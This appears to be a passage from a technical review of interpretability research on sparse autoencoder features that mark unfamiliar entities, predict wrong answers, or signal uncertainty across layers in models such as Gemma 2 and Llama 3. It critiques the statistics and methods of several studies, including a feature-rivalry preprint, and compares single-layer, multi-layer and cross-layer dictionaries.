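If a feature is active on 70 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones, its score s is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known-name features. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores peak around layer 9 and then level off. The best features in the two larger models are also in the middle layers, and so are the features that work for all four types of name. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and another responds to the real titles they are based on.

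Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models were unlikely to have seen. The unknown-name feature is active on 53 to 76 per cent of these titles, depending on the model, and the known-name feature on 6 to 22 per cent. Unfamiliar names also consist of less predictable tokens, but this is unlikely to explain when the features activate, because in ordinary web text their activations have almost no correlation with how predictable a token is.

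These features peak around layer 9, much earlier than the features that track output entropy. The two sets are measured against different labels and at different token positions. A model can recognise a name as soon as it has read it, but the entropy of its answer depends on computation through the last layer. The earlier peak therefore doesn't conflict with Patel and colleagues' results.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect refusals by asking chat versions of the models 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Both directions came from SAEs trained on the base model, so the refusals learned in chat training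 seem to rely partly on a distinction already present in the base model.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state itself, far outside the normal range. A second experiment avoids this problem by removing the direction instead of adding it. Ferrando and colleagues changed each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unknown-name direction d, scaled to length 1:

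$$W' = W - W d^{\top} d$$

Refusals fell sharply in Gemma 2 2B, which is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and adding the known-name direction in Llama didn't reduce refusals.

The features also influence attention in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, heads in layers 18 and 20 copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name direction at a famous name also reduces this attention. The signal is readable at about a third of the model's depth and affects heads at more than two thirds of it. In Gemma 2 9B, however, only one of ten comparisons showed that adding the top unknown-name direction lowered attention significantly more than adding a random feature did.

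The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports features for known entities in layers 4 to 10 of the same model, with the most at layer 10. It found them with transcoders, which reproduce what an MLP does instead of reconstructing the hidden state. The post also describes a related circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known entities suppress a default refusal. Haiku declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When researchers strengthen the "known answer" features, it names one anyway, apparently at random.

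The circuit also suggests how a model can give a wrong answer confidently. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the title of one he didn't write. Several of the features for known entities are weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough makes the model refuse to answer. Evidently, a familiar name can activate these features even when the model can't supply the requested fact.

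Ferrando and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of coming errors in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model with 18 layers. They compared right and wrong answers at a token just before the answer, leaving out refusals. One feature at layer 13 (normalised depth 0.72) predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.732. It is also active in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. They had an SAE for only that layer, so they couldn't test whether other layers predict errors better.

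### A sharp rise in Gemma-2-9B

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, describe wrong answers as a sudden change between layers, like a phase transition in physics. They studied Gemma-2-9B with an SAE of 131,072 features at each of its 42 layers, and 1,800 answers, half of them wrong. Their measure, which they call geometric potential energy, is the squared distance between an answer's feature activations z and the average activations of right answers:

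$$E = \lVert z - \mu_{\text{right}} \rVert^2$$

The energy gap at each layer is the average energy of wrong answers minus that of right answers. It stays close to zero from layer 0 to layer 22, then rises from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35, a 20.7-fold increase, and stays high until the last layer. Repeating the analysis on random samples of the answers gives nearly the same layer where the rise begins, so the shape of the curve is reproducible.

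What the curve measures is less clear. Write μ and V for the mean and total variance of the activations in each group. The gap is then

$$\Delta E = \lVert \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}} \rVert^2 + V_{\text{wrong}} - V_{\text{right}}$$

It can be large because the two groups have different means, or only because wrong answers vary more.

The energy also depends on the size of the activations, and Chen and colleagues describe no correction for this. Multiplying all activations by 4.55 would multiply the gap by 20.7 without making right and wrong answers any easier to tell apart. To grow that much over the 12 steps from layer 23 to layer 35, activations would have to grow by 13.5 per cent per layer. *Intrinsic Structure* found that hidden-state length grew by about 8 per cent per layer in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. At that rate, activation growth in Gemma-2-9B would multiply the gap by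 6.3, so it might account for a good part of the rise, though probably not all of it.

The "near zero" part of the curve is also partly due to the plot's scale. Even the gap of 5,862 at layer 23 is less than 5 per cent of the value at layer 35, so smaller gaps in earlier layers would be hard to see.

Chen and colleagues' own detection results show that early layers do contain information about errors. For each range of layers, they chose features and trained a logistic regression to detect wrong answers. They trained it on HaluEval and also tested it on TriviaQA:

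| Layers | Number of features | AUROC, HaluEval | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 100 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 23–35 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 29–41 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 13 random layers | 100 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| All 42 | 420 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Layers 0 to 12 reach an AUROC of 0.81 even though the energy gap there is close to zero, so the gap is a poor guide to whether a classifier can detect errors. Layers 23 to 35 do best, but they beat layers 29 to 41 by only 0.02 on TriviaQA, and the two ranges share seven layers. With 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers, each of those AUROC values has a standard error of about 0.007.

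The way Chen and colleagues chose features also favours later layers. A feature with activation z and direction f scores high if it directly raises the logit of the wrong answer compared with the right one:

$$C = z\, f \cdot (w_{\text{wrong}} - w_{\text{right}})$$

Here the two w vectors are the output matrix's directions for the two answers. Like the logit lens, this method skips the remaining blocks, so it can miss an early feature whose effect depends on later blocks. Chen and colleagues describe the chosen features as causally responsible for errors, but don't test this by suppressing or steering them.

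Choosing the right features matters more than choosing the right layers. With random features, narrowing the range from all 42 layers to layers 23 to 35 raises the AUROC on TriviaQA only from 0.63 to 0.64. Keeping all the layers but choosing features by their effect on the answer raises it to 0.78.

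## Do competing features mark uncertainty, and at which layers?

One study reports that sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B are more negatively correlated on questions where the model is uncertain, right after the first block and in the middle layers. But the differences are tiny, and the wording of the questions could produce them, especially after the first block.

The studies in the previous section mostly measured features one at a time. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) looks at pairs of features. The hypothesis is that when a model is uncertain, features for several possible answers become active at once and then suppress one another. When the model is confident, a single group of features should dominate.

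### What a negative correlation measures

Suppose that feature A stands for the composer Verdi and feature B for Puccini, and that they have these activations on four questions about operas:

| Question | A (Verdi) | B (Puccini) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both features have a mean of 2. The deviations from the mean are 2, 1, −1 and −2 for A and −2, −1, 1 and 2 for B. Multiplying the two deviations for each question and summing the products gives −10. Dividing by 10, the sum of squared deviations for either feature, gives a correlation of −1, which indicates the strongest possible competition.

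But on questions 1 and 4 only one of the two features is active, so they don't compete there. On a fifth question, both features might have an activation of 4 because the model is uncertain between the two composers. Strong activation of both features fits the idea of competition best, but adding this question weakens the negative correlation to −0.52. A negative correlation across questions therefore means that two features tend to be active on different questions.

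### Rivalry at 13 layers

The experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 blocks, and PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions. It went through these steps:

1. The model answered 2,000 of the questions 20 times each, with random sampling.
2. For each question, Harshavardhan computed H, the entropy of the first word of the answers divided by its largest possible value, log 20, so that it runs from 0 to 1.
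3. An uncertain group took 200 questions with H above 0.7, and a confident group took 200 with H below 0.5.
4. At every second layer from 0 to 24, a published SAE with 16,384 features converted the hidden state at the last token into feature activations.
5. Of the features with a mean activation above 0.01, up to 300 went into the analysis. The rivalry score of a group is the 5th percentile of the correlations between all pairs of these features, so a more negative score means stronger rivalry.

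H is 0.77 when ten first words occur twice each, and 0.46 when four occur five times each. A question to which the model gives four equally common answers could therefore still count as confident. Most questions in the confident group probably have a lower H than that, because the distribution of H has a cluster near 0.

Rivalry is strongest in the early layers and weakens towards the end in both groups. The uncertain group has the more negative score at most layers, but the difference is significant only at layer 0 (Mann–Whitney p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and layer 12 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵). Harshavardhan concludes that uncertainty appears in two stages, an early encoding stage and a middle stage that processes meaning.

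Layer 12 is halfway through the model, close to the depth at which probes detect context-memory conflicts in Llama, but the two measurements are too different for one to confirm the other. The features that track output entropy in other models are strongest in the last third of the layers, where rivalry does not differ significantly.

### 44,850 pairs from 200 questions

The 300 features form 44,850 pairs, and the test treats each pair's correlation as an independent observation. The correlations are far from independent, because each feature belongs to 299 pairs and all the correlations in a group come from the same 200 questions. If one unusual question strongly activates 30 features, it affects the correlations of all 435 pairs among them.

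The differences are also small, which the p-values don't show. If both groups supplied all 300 features, a p-value of 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶ corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.520 for telling the two groups' correlations apart, and the AUROC at layer 12 is 0.508.

Harshavardhan limited the analysis to 300 features to save computation. The next table shows what the same test would give if the AUROC stayed the same and only the number of features changed:

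| Features | Pairs | p at layer 0 | p at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.0005 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 600 | 179,700 | about 10⁻⁹⁸ | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

Every row has 200 questions per group, so changing the number of features hardly changes the evidence about uncertain questions in general. Yet layer 12 would not be significant with 100 features, and other layers might become significant with 600. The claim that rivalry marks uncertainty at exactly two layers therefore depends partly on a feature limit chosen for convenience. If the pairs at layer 0 were worth only 300 independent observations per group, an AUROC of 0.520 would give a p of about 0.39. Nobody knows how many independent observations the pairs are worth, but resampling questions instead of counting pairs would avoid the problem.

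The test compares the whole distribution of correlations, while the rivalry score describes only its lower end. The largest gap in the score is at layer 10, where the test shows no significant difference. Some rivalry would also appear by chance. Over 200 questions, the correlation between two unrelated features has a standard error of about 0.07, so the 5th percentile of such correlations would be near −0.12 if the features' activations were normally distributed.

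### Layer 0 comes after the first block

The layer 0 SAE reads a state that attention and an MLP have already processed once, although Harshavardhan writes that the layer 0 result shows uncertainty "before any self-attention or feed-forward processing". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the public collection that the SAEs come from. In that collection, layer 0 is the first block after the embedding, and its residual-stream SAEs are trained on the state after that block's MLP. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists the same location for a layer 0 SAE of Gemma 2 2B.

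Layer 0 is easy to mistake for the embedding, because index 0 does mean the embedding in other work, such as Liang and colleagues'. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* also includes a few experimental SAEs for the embeddings in a separate folder, but the rivalry study used the ordinary layer 0.

If all the prompts end with the same token, such as a question mark or a formatting marker, they have the same embedding at that position. The embedding then couldn't produce this result, because a feature that never varies can't correlate with anything.

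After one block, the last token can contain only a limited kind of information from the rest of the question. Attention in the first block reads the embeddings of the earlier tokens, so the last token receives a weighted mixture of separate words and word fragments, which the MLP then processes. This is enough to distinguish a question containing "composer" from one containing "capital". But the model is very unlikely to have looked up a fact about an opera whose title spans several tokens, because no earlier position has combined those tokens yet. Features at this depth can be similarly simple, such as Neuronpedia's example from layer 0, which responds to the name "Joe".

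### Different questions in the two groups

Different words in the two groups of questions would be enough to produce different correlations. Harshavardhan took both groups from PopQA to keep the subject area, question format and type of answer constant. But PopQA has 16 kinds of question, each with its own template, such as "What is the capital of [name]?" or "Who was the composer of [name]?". According to the preprint's appendix, the questions with the lowest entropy include ones about the capitals of major countries and who wrote famous works, while those with high entropy ask about directors of rare films and composers of little-known works. Splitting the questions by entropy therefore probably also splits them by template.

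*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA, gives further reason to expect this. The kind of question and the popularity of the name both strongly predict whether a model answers correctly. Popularity correlates with accuracy at roughly 0.4 in the largest GPT-3 model tested but only about 0.1 in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the template may matter relatively more in a model as small as Gemma 2 2B. Some templates also have few plausible answers. For questions about colour, models often output a common one such as red, which would keep the entropy low even when they haven't learned the correct answer.

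Templates can create rivalry without any competition. Suppose that a group contains k templates in equal numbers and that each of k features is active on exactly one of them, always with the same strength. Every pair of these features then has a correlation of −1/(k − 1):

| Templates in the group | Correlation between their features |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.33 |
| 8 | −0.14 |
| 16 | −0.07 |

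If the uncertain questions were mostly about directors, composers, producers and screenwriters while the confident ones covered all 16 templates, that difference alone would make competition between features stronger in the uncertain group. Harshavardhan doesn't report how many questions of each kind the groups contain, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown. It could also affect layer 12, since later blocks can still read the wording from the residual stream.

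Feature selection may add to the difference. The preprint defines the selection for one set of prompts at a time, so the features may differ between the two groups. It also gives the activation function as a plain ReLU, whereas Gemma Scope's SAEs set every activation below a learned threshold to zero. This may just be simplified notation, but if the threshold was left out, the correlations would include weak activations that the SAE should discard.

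Applying SAEs trained on the base model to an instruction-tuned model is probably a less serious problem. Lieberum and colleagues tested this on answers from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and found that base-model SAEs harmed its predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model did.

### Steering along a rivalry axis

To test whether rival features affect the output, Harshavardhan took the 20 most negatively correlated pairs at layer 10 and computed the difference between their decoder directions, d_A and d_B:

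$$v = \frac{d_A - d_B}{\lVert d_A - d_B\rVert}$$

The experiment added the rivalry direction, multiplied by 5, 10 or 20, to the last token's hidden state and counted how many of 50 uncertain questions got a different output. When multiplied by 5, the rivalry direction changed the output more often than a random direction for 15 of the 20 pairs. It changed an average of 10 of the 50 outputs, compared with 7 for the random direction. When multiplied by 10, it changed more outputs than the random direction for 14 pairs, and at 20 its advantage shrank further.

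If the two kinds of direction were equally effective and the pairs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur in 4 per cent of experiments, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur in 12 per cent. Neither result is significant after correcting for the three strengths tested.

The random comparison is also less stable than the preprint suggests. Harshavardhan averaged ten random vectors and scaled the result to length 1, which produces a single random direction. Steering along ten random directions separately and averaging the ten rates would give a stable baseline.

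Even if the differences between rival features clearly affected the output more than random directions did, this would be weak evidence that rivalry matters. SAE directions come from patterns in the model's own hidden states, so many of them probably affect the output more than a random direction does. The test lacks a control that uses the difference between two uncorrelated or positively correlated features. Among the 20 pairs tested, those with stronger rivalry did not clearly have larger effects.

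More specifically, if the features compete, adding v should favour one answer and subtracting it should favour the other. Harshavardhan counted any change in the output, whichever answer it favoured. SpARE, by comparison, moved answers towards either the passage or the model's memory, as intended. Steering with v at layer 10 also can't confirm anything about layers 0 and 12, the two significant layers.

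### A score for single questions

A correlation needs several prompts, so it can't score rivalry on a single question. Harshavardhan instead took the 50 most active features at layer 10, computed the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of every pair, and used the 5th percentile as the score. Over the 400 questions, this score predicts whether the answer is right with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token.

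Decoder directions are fixed once the SAE is trained, so the activations affect the score only by determining which 50 features enter the calculation. Two prompts with the same 50 features get the same score even if a feature is dominant in one and barely active in the other. The score therefore describes how those features' decoder directions are arranged, not whether the features suppress each other on a given prompt.

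A negative cosine similarity can result from SAE training. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows in small artificial examples that an SAE mixes negatively correlated features together when it is allowed too few active features. If concepts f₀ and f₁ rarely occur together, the SAE may learn f₁ − 0.2f₀ in place of f₁. This direction has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with f₀, even if the model stores the two concepts at right angles. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds the same kind of mixing when the dictionary has too few features. The score may therefore partly reflect which concepts rarely occurred together in the SAE's training text.

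*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) adds that standard SAEs push all their directions towards orthogonality, which would leave only a narrow range for the score. In this model's 2,304-dimensional space, the 5th percentile for random directions is about −0.03.

The AUROC of 0.689 is still unlikely to be due to chance. If 30 per cent of the answers were right, its standard error would be about 0.03. But a score that only reflected the question's template could also beat chance, because some kinds of question are easier than others. Leaving out the questions with intermediate entropy probably raises both AUROC values. The preprint doesn't compare the score with a predictor that uses only the template, or test whether the score adds predictive information beyond the top token's probability.

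### Measuring interaction by intervention

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the rivalry results, but other work on pairs of features helps to interpret them. *PolySAE* (2026) compared a standard SAE with one whose decoder includes terms for pairs of features. In the standard SAE, the covariance between two features mostly reflects how often they are active together (r = 0.82). The interaction strengths that the new decoder learned are almost unrelated to how often the features are active together (r = 0.06), so the correlation between two features is a poor measure of their interaction.

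Interventions can measure interaction directly. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, take the 16 most active features for a prompt, remove many different subsets of them from the hidden state, and measure the model's response each time. If the features act independently, the effect of a subset is the sum of the individual effects. For two features, the departure from this sum is

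$$\Delta = g(A,B) - g(A) - g(B) + g(\varnothing)$$

where g(A, B) is the response with both features present and g(∅) the response with neither. Suppose that the response is 0 with neither feature, 2 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 1 with both. The individual effects add up to 3, so Δ is −2, and the best additive model leaves half of the variation unexplained. Such a result would be a much better sign of competition than a negative correlation, because adding B reduces the response that A produces.

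Ma and colleagues measured the unexplained share in 57 combinations of model, layer and task. The typical value was above zero in all of them but often small, such as 2 per cent for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. In the three main models, completing factual statements involved more interaction than copying text or making verbs agree. In all 18 main comparisons, adding terms for pairs improved predictions of which subsets would have the larger effect, although the additive model was already very accurate. The average rank correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996.

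Some of these interactions are reinforcing and others are competitive, and the study didn't compare confident with uncertain questions. Applying the method to the two PopQA groups at each layer would test the idea behind feature rivalry much more directly.

*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) also uses interventions, but to study competition between candidate answers in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. In all three models, removing one route through attention weakened the relative support for the fact stated later in the prompt. Its "early" and "late" effects seem to be named for the order of the facts rather than for layers, so they don't help locate competition by depth.

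### A decisive test of the layer 0 result

A better experiment would hold the wording constant and treat questions as the units of evidence:

1. Take equal numbers of confident and uncertain questions from each template, with names of similar length.
2. Choose one set of features at each layer and use it for both groups.
3. Compute the difference in the rivalry score at every layer.
4. Shuffle the labels "confident" and "uncertain" among the questions within each template, recompute the differences, and repeat this 10,000 times.
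5. Put the layers on a common scale and record the largest difference across all 13 layers for each shuffle. Accept a real difference only if it exceeds 95 per cent of these values.

If the layer 0 difference disappears, the original result probably came from the templates. If it remains, the experiment should be repeated with other dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that about 35 per cent of features in a small Pythia model's SAE had no match in other SAEs that differed only in their random starting point, even when nine SAEs were compared. Gemma Scope already provides a second dictionary size and several sparsity levels at layer 0.

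A difference that passed all these tests could still come from the names, since obscure names probably contain rarer tokens. Training the other 25 blocks on the answers to the uncertain questions, with the embeddings and first block frozen, would make the model confident but would not change its hidden states at layer 0 or the rivalry score computed from them. At that depth, rivalry can at most reflect that a question contains the kind of words that tend to make questions difficult for the model.

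## How far can sparse autoencoder results from different layers be compared?

Any comparison of SAE results across layers, including a proper test of feature rivalry, has to put the layers on a common scale. Each layer normally has its own dictionary, and the number of features and their effect sizes depend on that dictionary as well as the model. A difference between layers 5 and 25 may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the model. Some newer methods train one dictionary for all layers or link neighbouring dictionaries, which makes it easier to follow a feature across layers, but the studies that introduced them didn't measure uncertainty.

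### Separate dictionaries

Suppose that a model carries exactly the same uncertainty signal at layers 5 and 25. The layer 5 dictionary has one feature for it. The layer 25 dictionary has four, one for each of four subjects, and together they are active on exactly the same questions as the single feature. If every active feature has an activation of 1, the results are:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
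| Features that track uncertainty | 1 | 4 |
| Uncertain questions on which each is active | 80% | 20% |
| Confident questions on which each is active | 20% | 5% |
| Cohen's d of each feature | 1.5 | 0.47 |

Layer 25 has four uncertainty features instead of one, each with less than a third of the single feature's effect size. Neither difference is evidence about the model, because the four features add up to the single one. This division of one feature into several narrower ones is called feature splitting.

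A dictionary also fits other layers badly. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a separate SAE on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small model with six layers, and tested it on the other layers. They left out the last layer, whose hidden state mostly represents the next-token prediction. The table gives the share of the variance in the hidden states that each SAE fails to reconstruct:

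| Trained on | Tested on layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.067 | 0.380 | 0.634 | 0.660 | 0.676 |
| Layer 1 | 0.296 | 0.101 | 0.473 | 0.576 | 0.645 |
| Layer 2 | 0.653 | 0.427 | 0.102 | 0.439 | 0.609 |
| Layer 3 | 0.709 | 0.582 | 0.338 | 0.091 | 0.474 |
| Layer 4 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.570 | 0.404 | 0.136 |
| All layers | 0.069 | 0.112 | 0.121 | 0.104 | 0.137 |

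In a six-layer model, an SAE leaves 7 to 14 per cent of the variance unexplained at the layer it was trained on and 30 to 47 per cent one layer away. The mismatch between adjacent layers is probably smaller in a 32-layer model, where each layer is a smaller fraction of the depth. Lawson and colleagues found that hidden states at adjacent layers are more alike in larger models.

### Eight dictionaries for one model

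Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, report how much the SAEs for a single model can differ. They tested published SAEs with 131,072 features each at eight layers of Llama-3-8B. At each layer, they kept the 64 largest activations per token and recorded which features appeared among them at least once in a sample of web text. They also replaced the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining blocks as usual, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

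| Layer | Share of features that appeared | Extra loss, bits per token | Same top prediction as the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.5% | 10.4 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 64.2% | 9.9 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 67.6% | 6.8 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 67.6% | 5.4 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 83.7% | 3.5 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 91.3% | 2.6 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 96.4% | 2.6 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 0.9 | 67.0% |

At layer 4, 58,320 features never appeared, compared with 372 at layer 30. If 1 per cent of the features that did appear at each layer passed a test for uncertainty, the count would be 728 at layer 4 and 1,307 at layer 30. This 80 per cent rise would come entirely from the difference in how many features appeared. Some of the missing features may be rare rather than dead, since the share of features that appeared at layer 30 is 99.7 per cent with all the text but 97.8 per cent with an eighth of it.

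The differences in reconstruction are even larger. The original model has a loss of 5.3 bits per token, and giving every token the same probability would give a loss of 17.0 bits. With the layer 4 reconstruction, the loss is 15.7 bits, so the model predicts little better than uniform guessing.

The early SAEs may be better than they appear from these numbers. The SAEs may not have been trained to keep exactly 64 features, and imposing that rule could do more damage at some layers than at others. In Pythia-70m, Lawson and colleagues' single-layer SAEs raised the loss by less than one bit at each of the five layers tested. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also found much smaller differences between layers in GPT-2 Small, so the strong improvement with depth isn't a general property of SAEs.

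Patel and colleagues' effect sizes for uncertainty features also rise with depth in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used different SAEs from those in the table, so the table doesn't explain their result. Ruling out dictionary quality as a cause would require the same measurements for their SAEs.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE splits each hidden state into a reconstruction and an error:

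$$h^{(\ell)} = \hat h^{(\ell)} + \varepsilon^{(\ell)}$$

A linear probe on the hidden state has access to both the SAE's reconstruction and its error, while a search through SAE features can find only what is in the reconstruction. Patel and colleagues' suppression method leaves the error in place, so any uncertainty signal in the error would remain.

An SAE's reconstruction error can contain information that the model uses. In preliminary experiments on subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, the error's influence peaked at layer 17 of 26 and fell sharply after layer 18. Removing the errors from the circuit destroyed its performance, but restoring a small group of features in the late-middle layers repaired it completely. This may be because the errors hold intermediate results that become ordinary features only in later layers. If an uncertainty signal behaved this way, a probe would detect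 it at an earlier layer than SAE features would.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose a test of whether a reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictions. Let R(M) be the original model's expected loss and R(S) its loss when it uses the reconstruction, restricted to features seen in the sample. Their bound is

$$R(M) \le R(S) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$$

where ε is the average gap between the losses with and without the reconstruction, η is the chance that a new text needs a feature outside the sample, and Δ is the width of the range of possible losses. A layer passes if the right-hand side, plus a margin for sampling error, is below the 17.0 bits of uniform guessing. Layers 20 to 30 pass with enough data. Layers 4 to 16 would fail even with unlimited data.

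This pass mark is a poor guide to the quality of an SAE, and the direct measurements in the table are more informative. The reconstruction gap counts twice, because R(S) already includes it. At layer 16 the three terms are 10.7, 5.4 and 0.9 bits, so their total is just above the limit. Layer 24 passes even though its reconstruction changes the model's top prediction more than half the time.

Even the extra loss depends on the layer's depth as well as the dictionary's quality, since an error at layer 4 passes through many more blocks than one at layer 30. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran the model with the original hidden state and with the reconstructed one, then compared the runs a few blocks later. The runs diverged quickly when the state was replaced at layer 4 or 8. At layers 12 to 20 the difference was small at first but grew, and at layers 24 to 30 it stayed small. The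 later SAEs therefore seem to reconstruct their layers better, and later blocks also amplify their errors less.

Feature labels from the logit lens can also be hard to compare across layers, because the method is less reliable at earlier layers. For a prompt that should continue with "silent", the logit lens labels one of the most active features at layer 24 "silent, silence, quiet". At layer 12, one of the top labels is "isses, /full, ARRIER", but that feature may be just as meaningful as the one at layer 24.

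### One dictionary for all layers

The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues is a single network trained on the hidden states from all layers, with each hidden state as a separate training example. Every layer therefore shares one dictionary, and feature 500, for example, has the same direction at every layer. The method also rescales each hidden state before encoding it and keeps the same number of active features at every layer (32 by default). This removes the differences in length and sparsity that complicate comparisons between ordinary SAEs.

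In Pythia-70m, the shared dictionary reconstructs each layer about as well as a dictionary trained on that layer alone (last row of the first results table). It works less well in Gemma 2 2B, the model used in the rivalry study, where it leaves 21 per cent of the variance unexplained. Using its reconstructions there raises the loss by 1.48, more than in any other model tested.

The researchers expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay active, because the residual stream preserves information. To test this, they measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over the layers. Take two imaginary features:

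| | Feature X | Feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| Active at | Layer 4 on half of the tokens, layer 8 on the rest | Layers 4 and 8 equally on every token |
| Variance of the layer number, all tokens together | 4 | 4 |
| Variance of the layer number, one token | 0 | 4 |

Most features appear at many different layers across a large set of text, but on any one prompt most are active at a single layer. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a single feature is active is on average 54 to 88 per cent of the variance for all features together. Within one token, the variance is only about 1 to 10 per cent of the feature's total.

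A feature can therefore be active at layer 10 on one question and at layer 14 on another, and an average over questions at layer 12 could miss it both times. When a feature disappears at the next layer, the information may still be there. The feature may have narrowly missed the top 32, or the model may now store the information in a slightly different direction that another feature captures.

Correcting for such changes with a tuned lens before encoding kept features active across somewhat more layers for a single prompt, but didn't change the overall pattern. Lawson and colleagues conclude that the drift of representations between layers is a serious obstacle to identifying meaningful variables with SAEs.

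Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, go further. A crosscoder reads the hidden states of several layers together and produces a single list of activations z. A separate decoder for each layer then reconstructs that layer's hidden state:

$$\hat h^{(\ell)} = W_{dec}^{(\ell)}\, z + b^{(\ell)}$$

In a crosscoder, the length of a feature's decoder vector at each layer shows where the feature is typically strong. But the feature's activation on a given token is one number for all layers, so a crosscoder can't show at which layer the model becomes uncertain about a particular question. Lawson and colleagues first tried a similar design that joined the hidden states of all layers into one long vector, but abandoned it largely because it couldn't show features changing across layers.

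### Linking each layer to the next

Another approach keeps a separate dictionary for each layer but trains the dictionaries to fit together. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, first train the features at each layer to predict the next layer's hidden state. They then refine them from the output backwards:

1. The features at the last layer learn to reproduce the model's output probabilities.
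2. With those features frozen, the features one layer earlier learn to predict them.
3. The process continues layer by layer down to the first.

For an intermediate layer t, the second stage minimises

$$\big\lVert \hat z^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \big\rVert_2^2$$

where z contains the feature activations that the next layer's encoder computes from the real hidden state, and ẑ contains those it computes from the prediction.

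To check whether features have clear successors, Kaneko and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature's decoder direction would activate every feature at the next layer. The table gives the average share of this total that goes to the five strongest connections:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.206 | 0.231 | 0.195 |
| Crosscoders | 0.345 | 0.374 | 0.333 |
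| One encoder for all layers, separate decoders | 0.185 | 0.207 | 0.172 |
| Sparse-to-sparse learning | 0.495 | 0.545 | 0.488 |

The researchers point out that this measure partly overlaps with the training objective, so a high score is expected. Their steering experiments are more independent evidence. When they adjusted all methods to change the output distribution by the same amount, sparse-to-sparse features had the largest effect on sentiment or truthfulness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task.

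The links can show what happens to a feature across layers. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" keeps a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech splits into one for what was said and one for who said it. A feature for local syntax gradually loses its successor.

Even with these links, feature counts and effect sizes aren't on the same scale across layers, because features can still split and merge. The training method could also shift the apparent depth of a signal, because each layer's features are trained to predict later features and may capture information that helps with this before the model has turned it into an uncertainty signal.

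### Single features and dense probes

A dense probe uses the whole hidden state and needs no dictionary. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such probes in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and trained a linear probe on the last token to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The AUROC at the best layer ranges from 0.80 to 0.97. The best layer is the last one in the three GPT-2 models and lies at 46 to 75 per cent of the depth in the other eight, close to the range that Cohen and colleagues found for models' own answers.

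Cho and colleagues examined an SAE with 24,576 features at layer 6 of 12 in the smallest GPT-2 model. The activations of 307 features correlate significantly with correctness, but the strongest correlation is 0.238, so that feature explains less than 6 per cent of the variance. They report that linear probes explain over 35 per cent, and conclude that the signal is spread over many SAE features.

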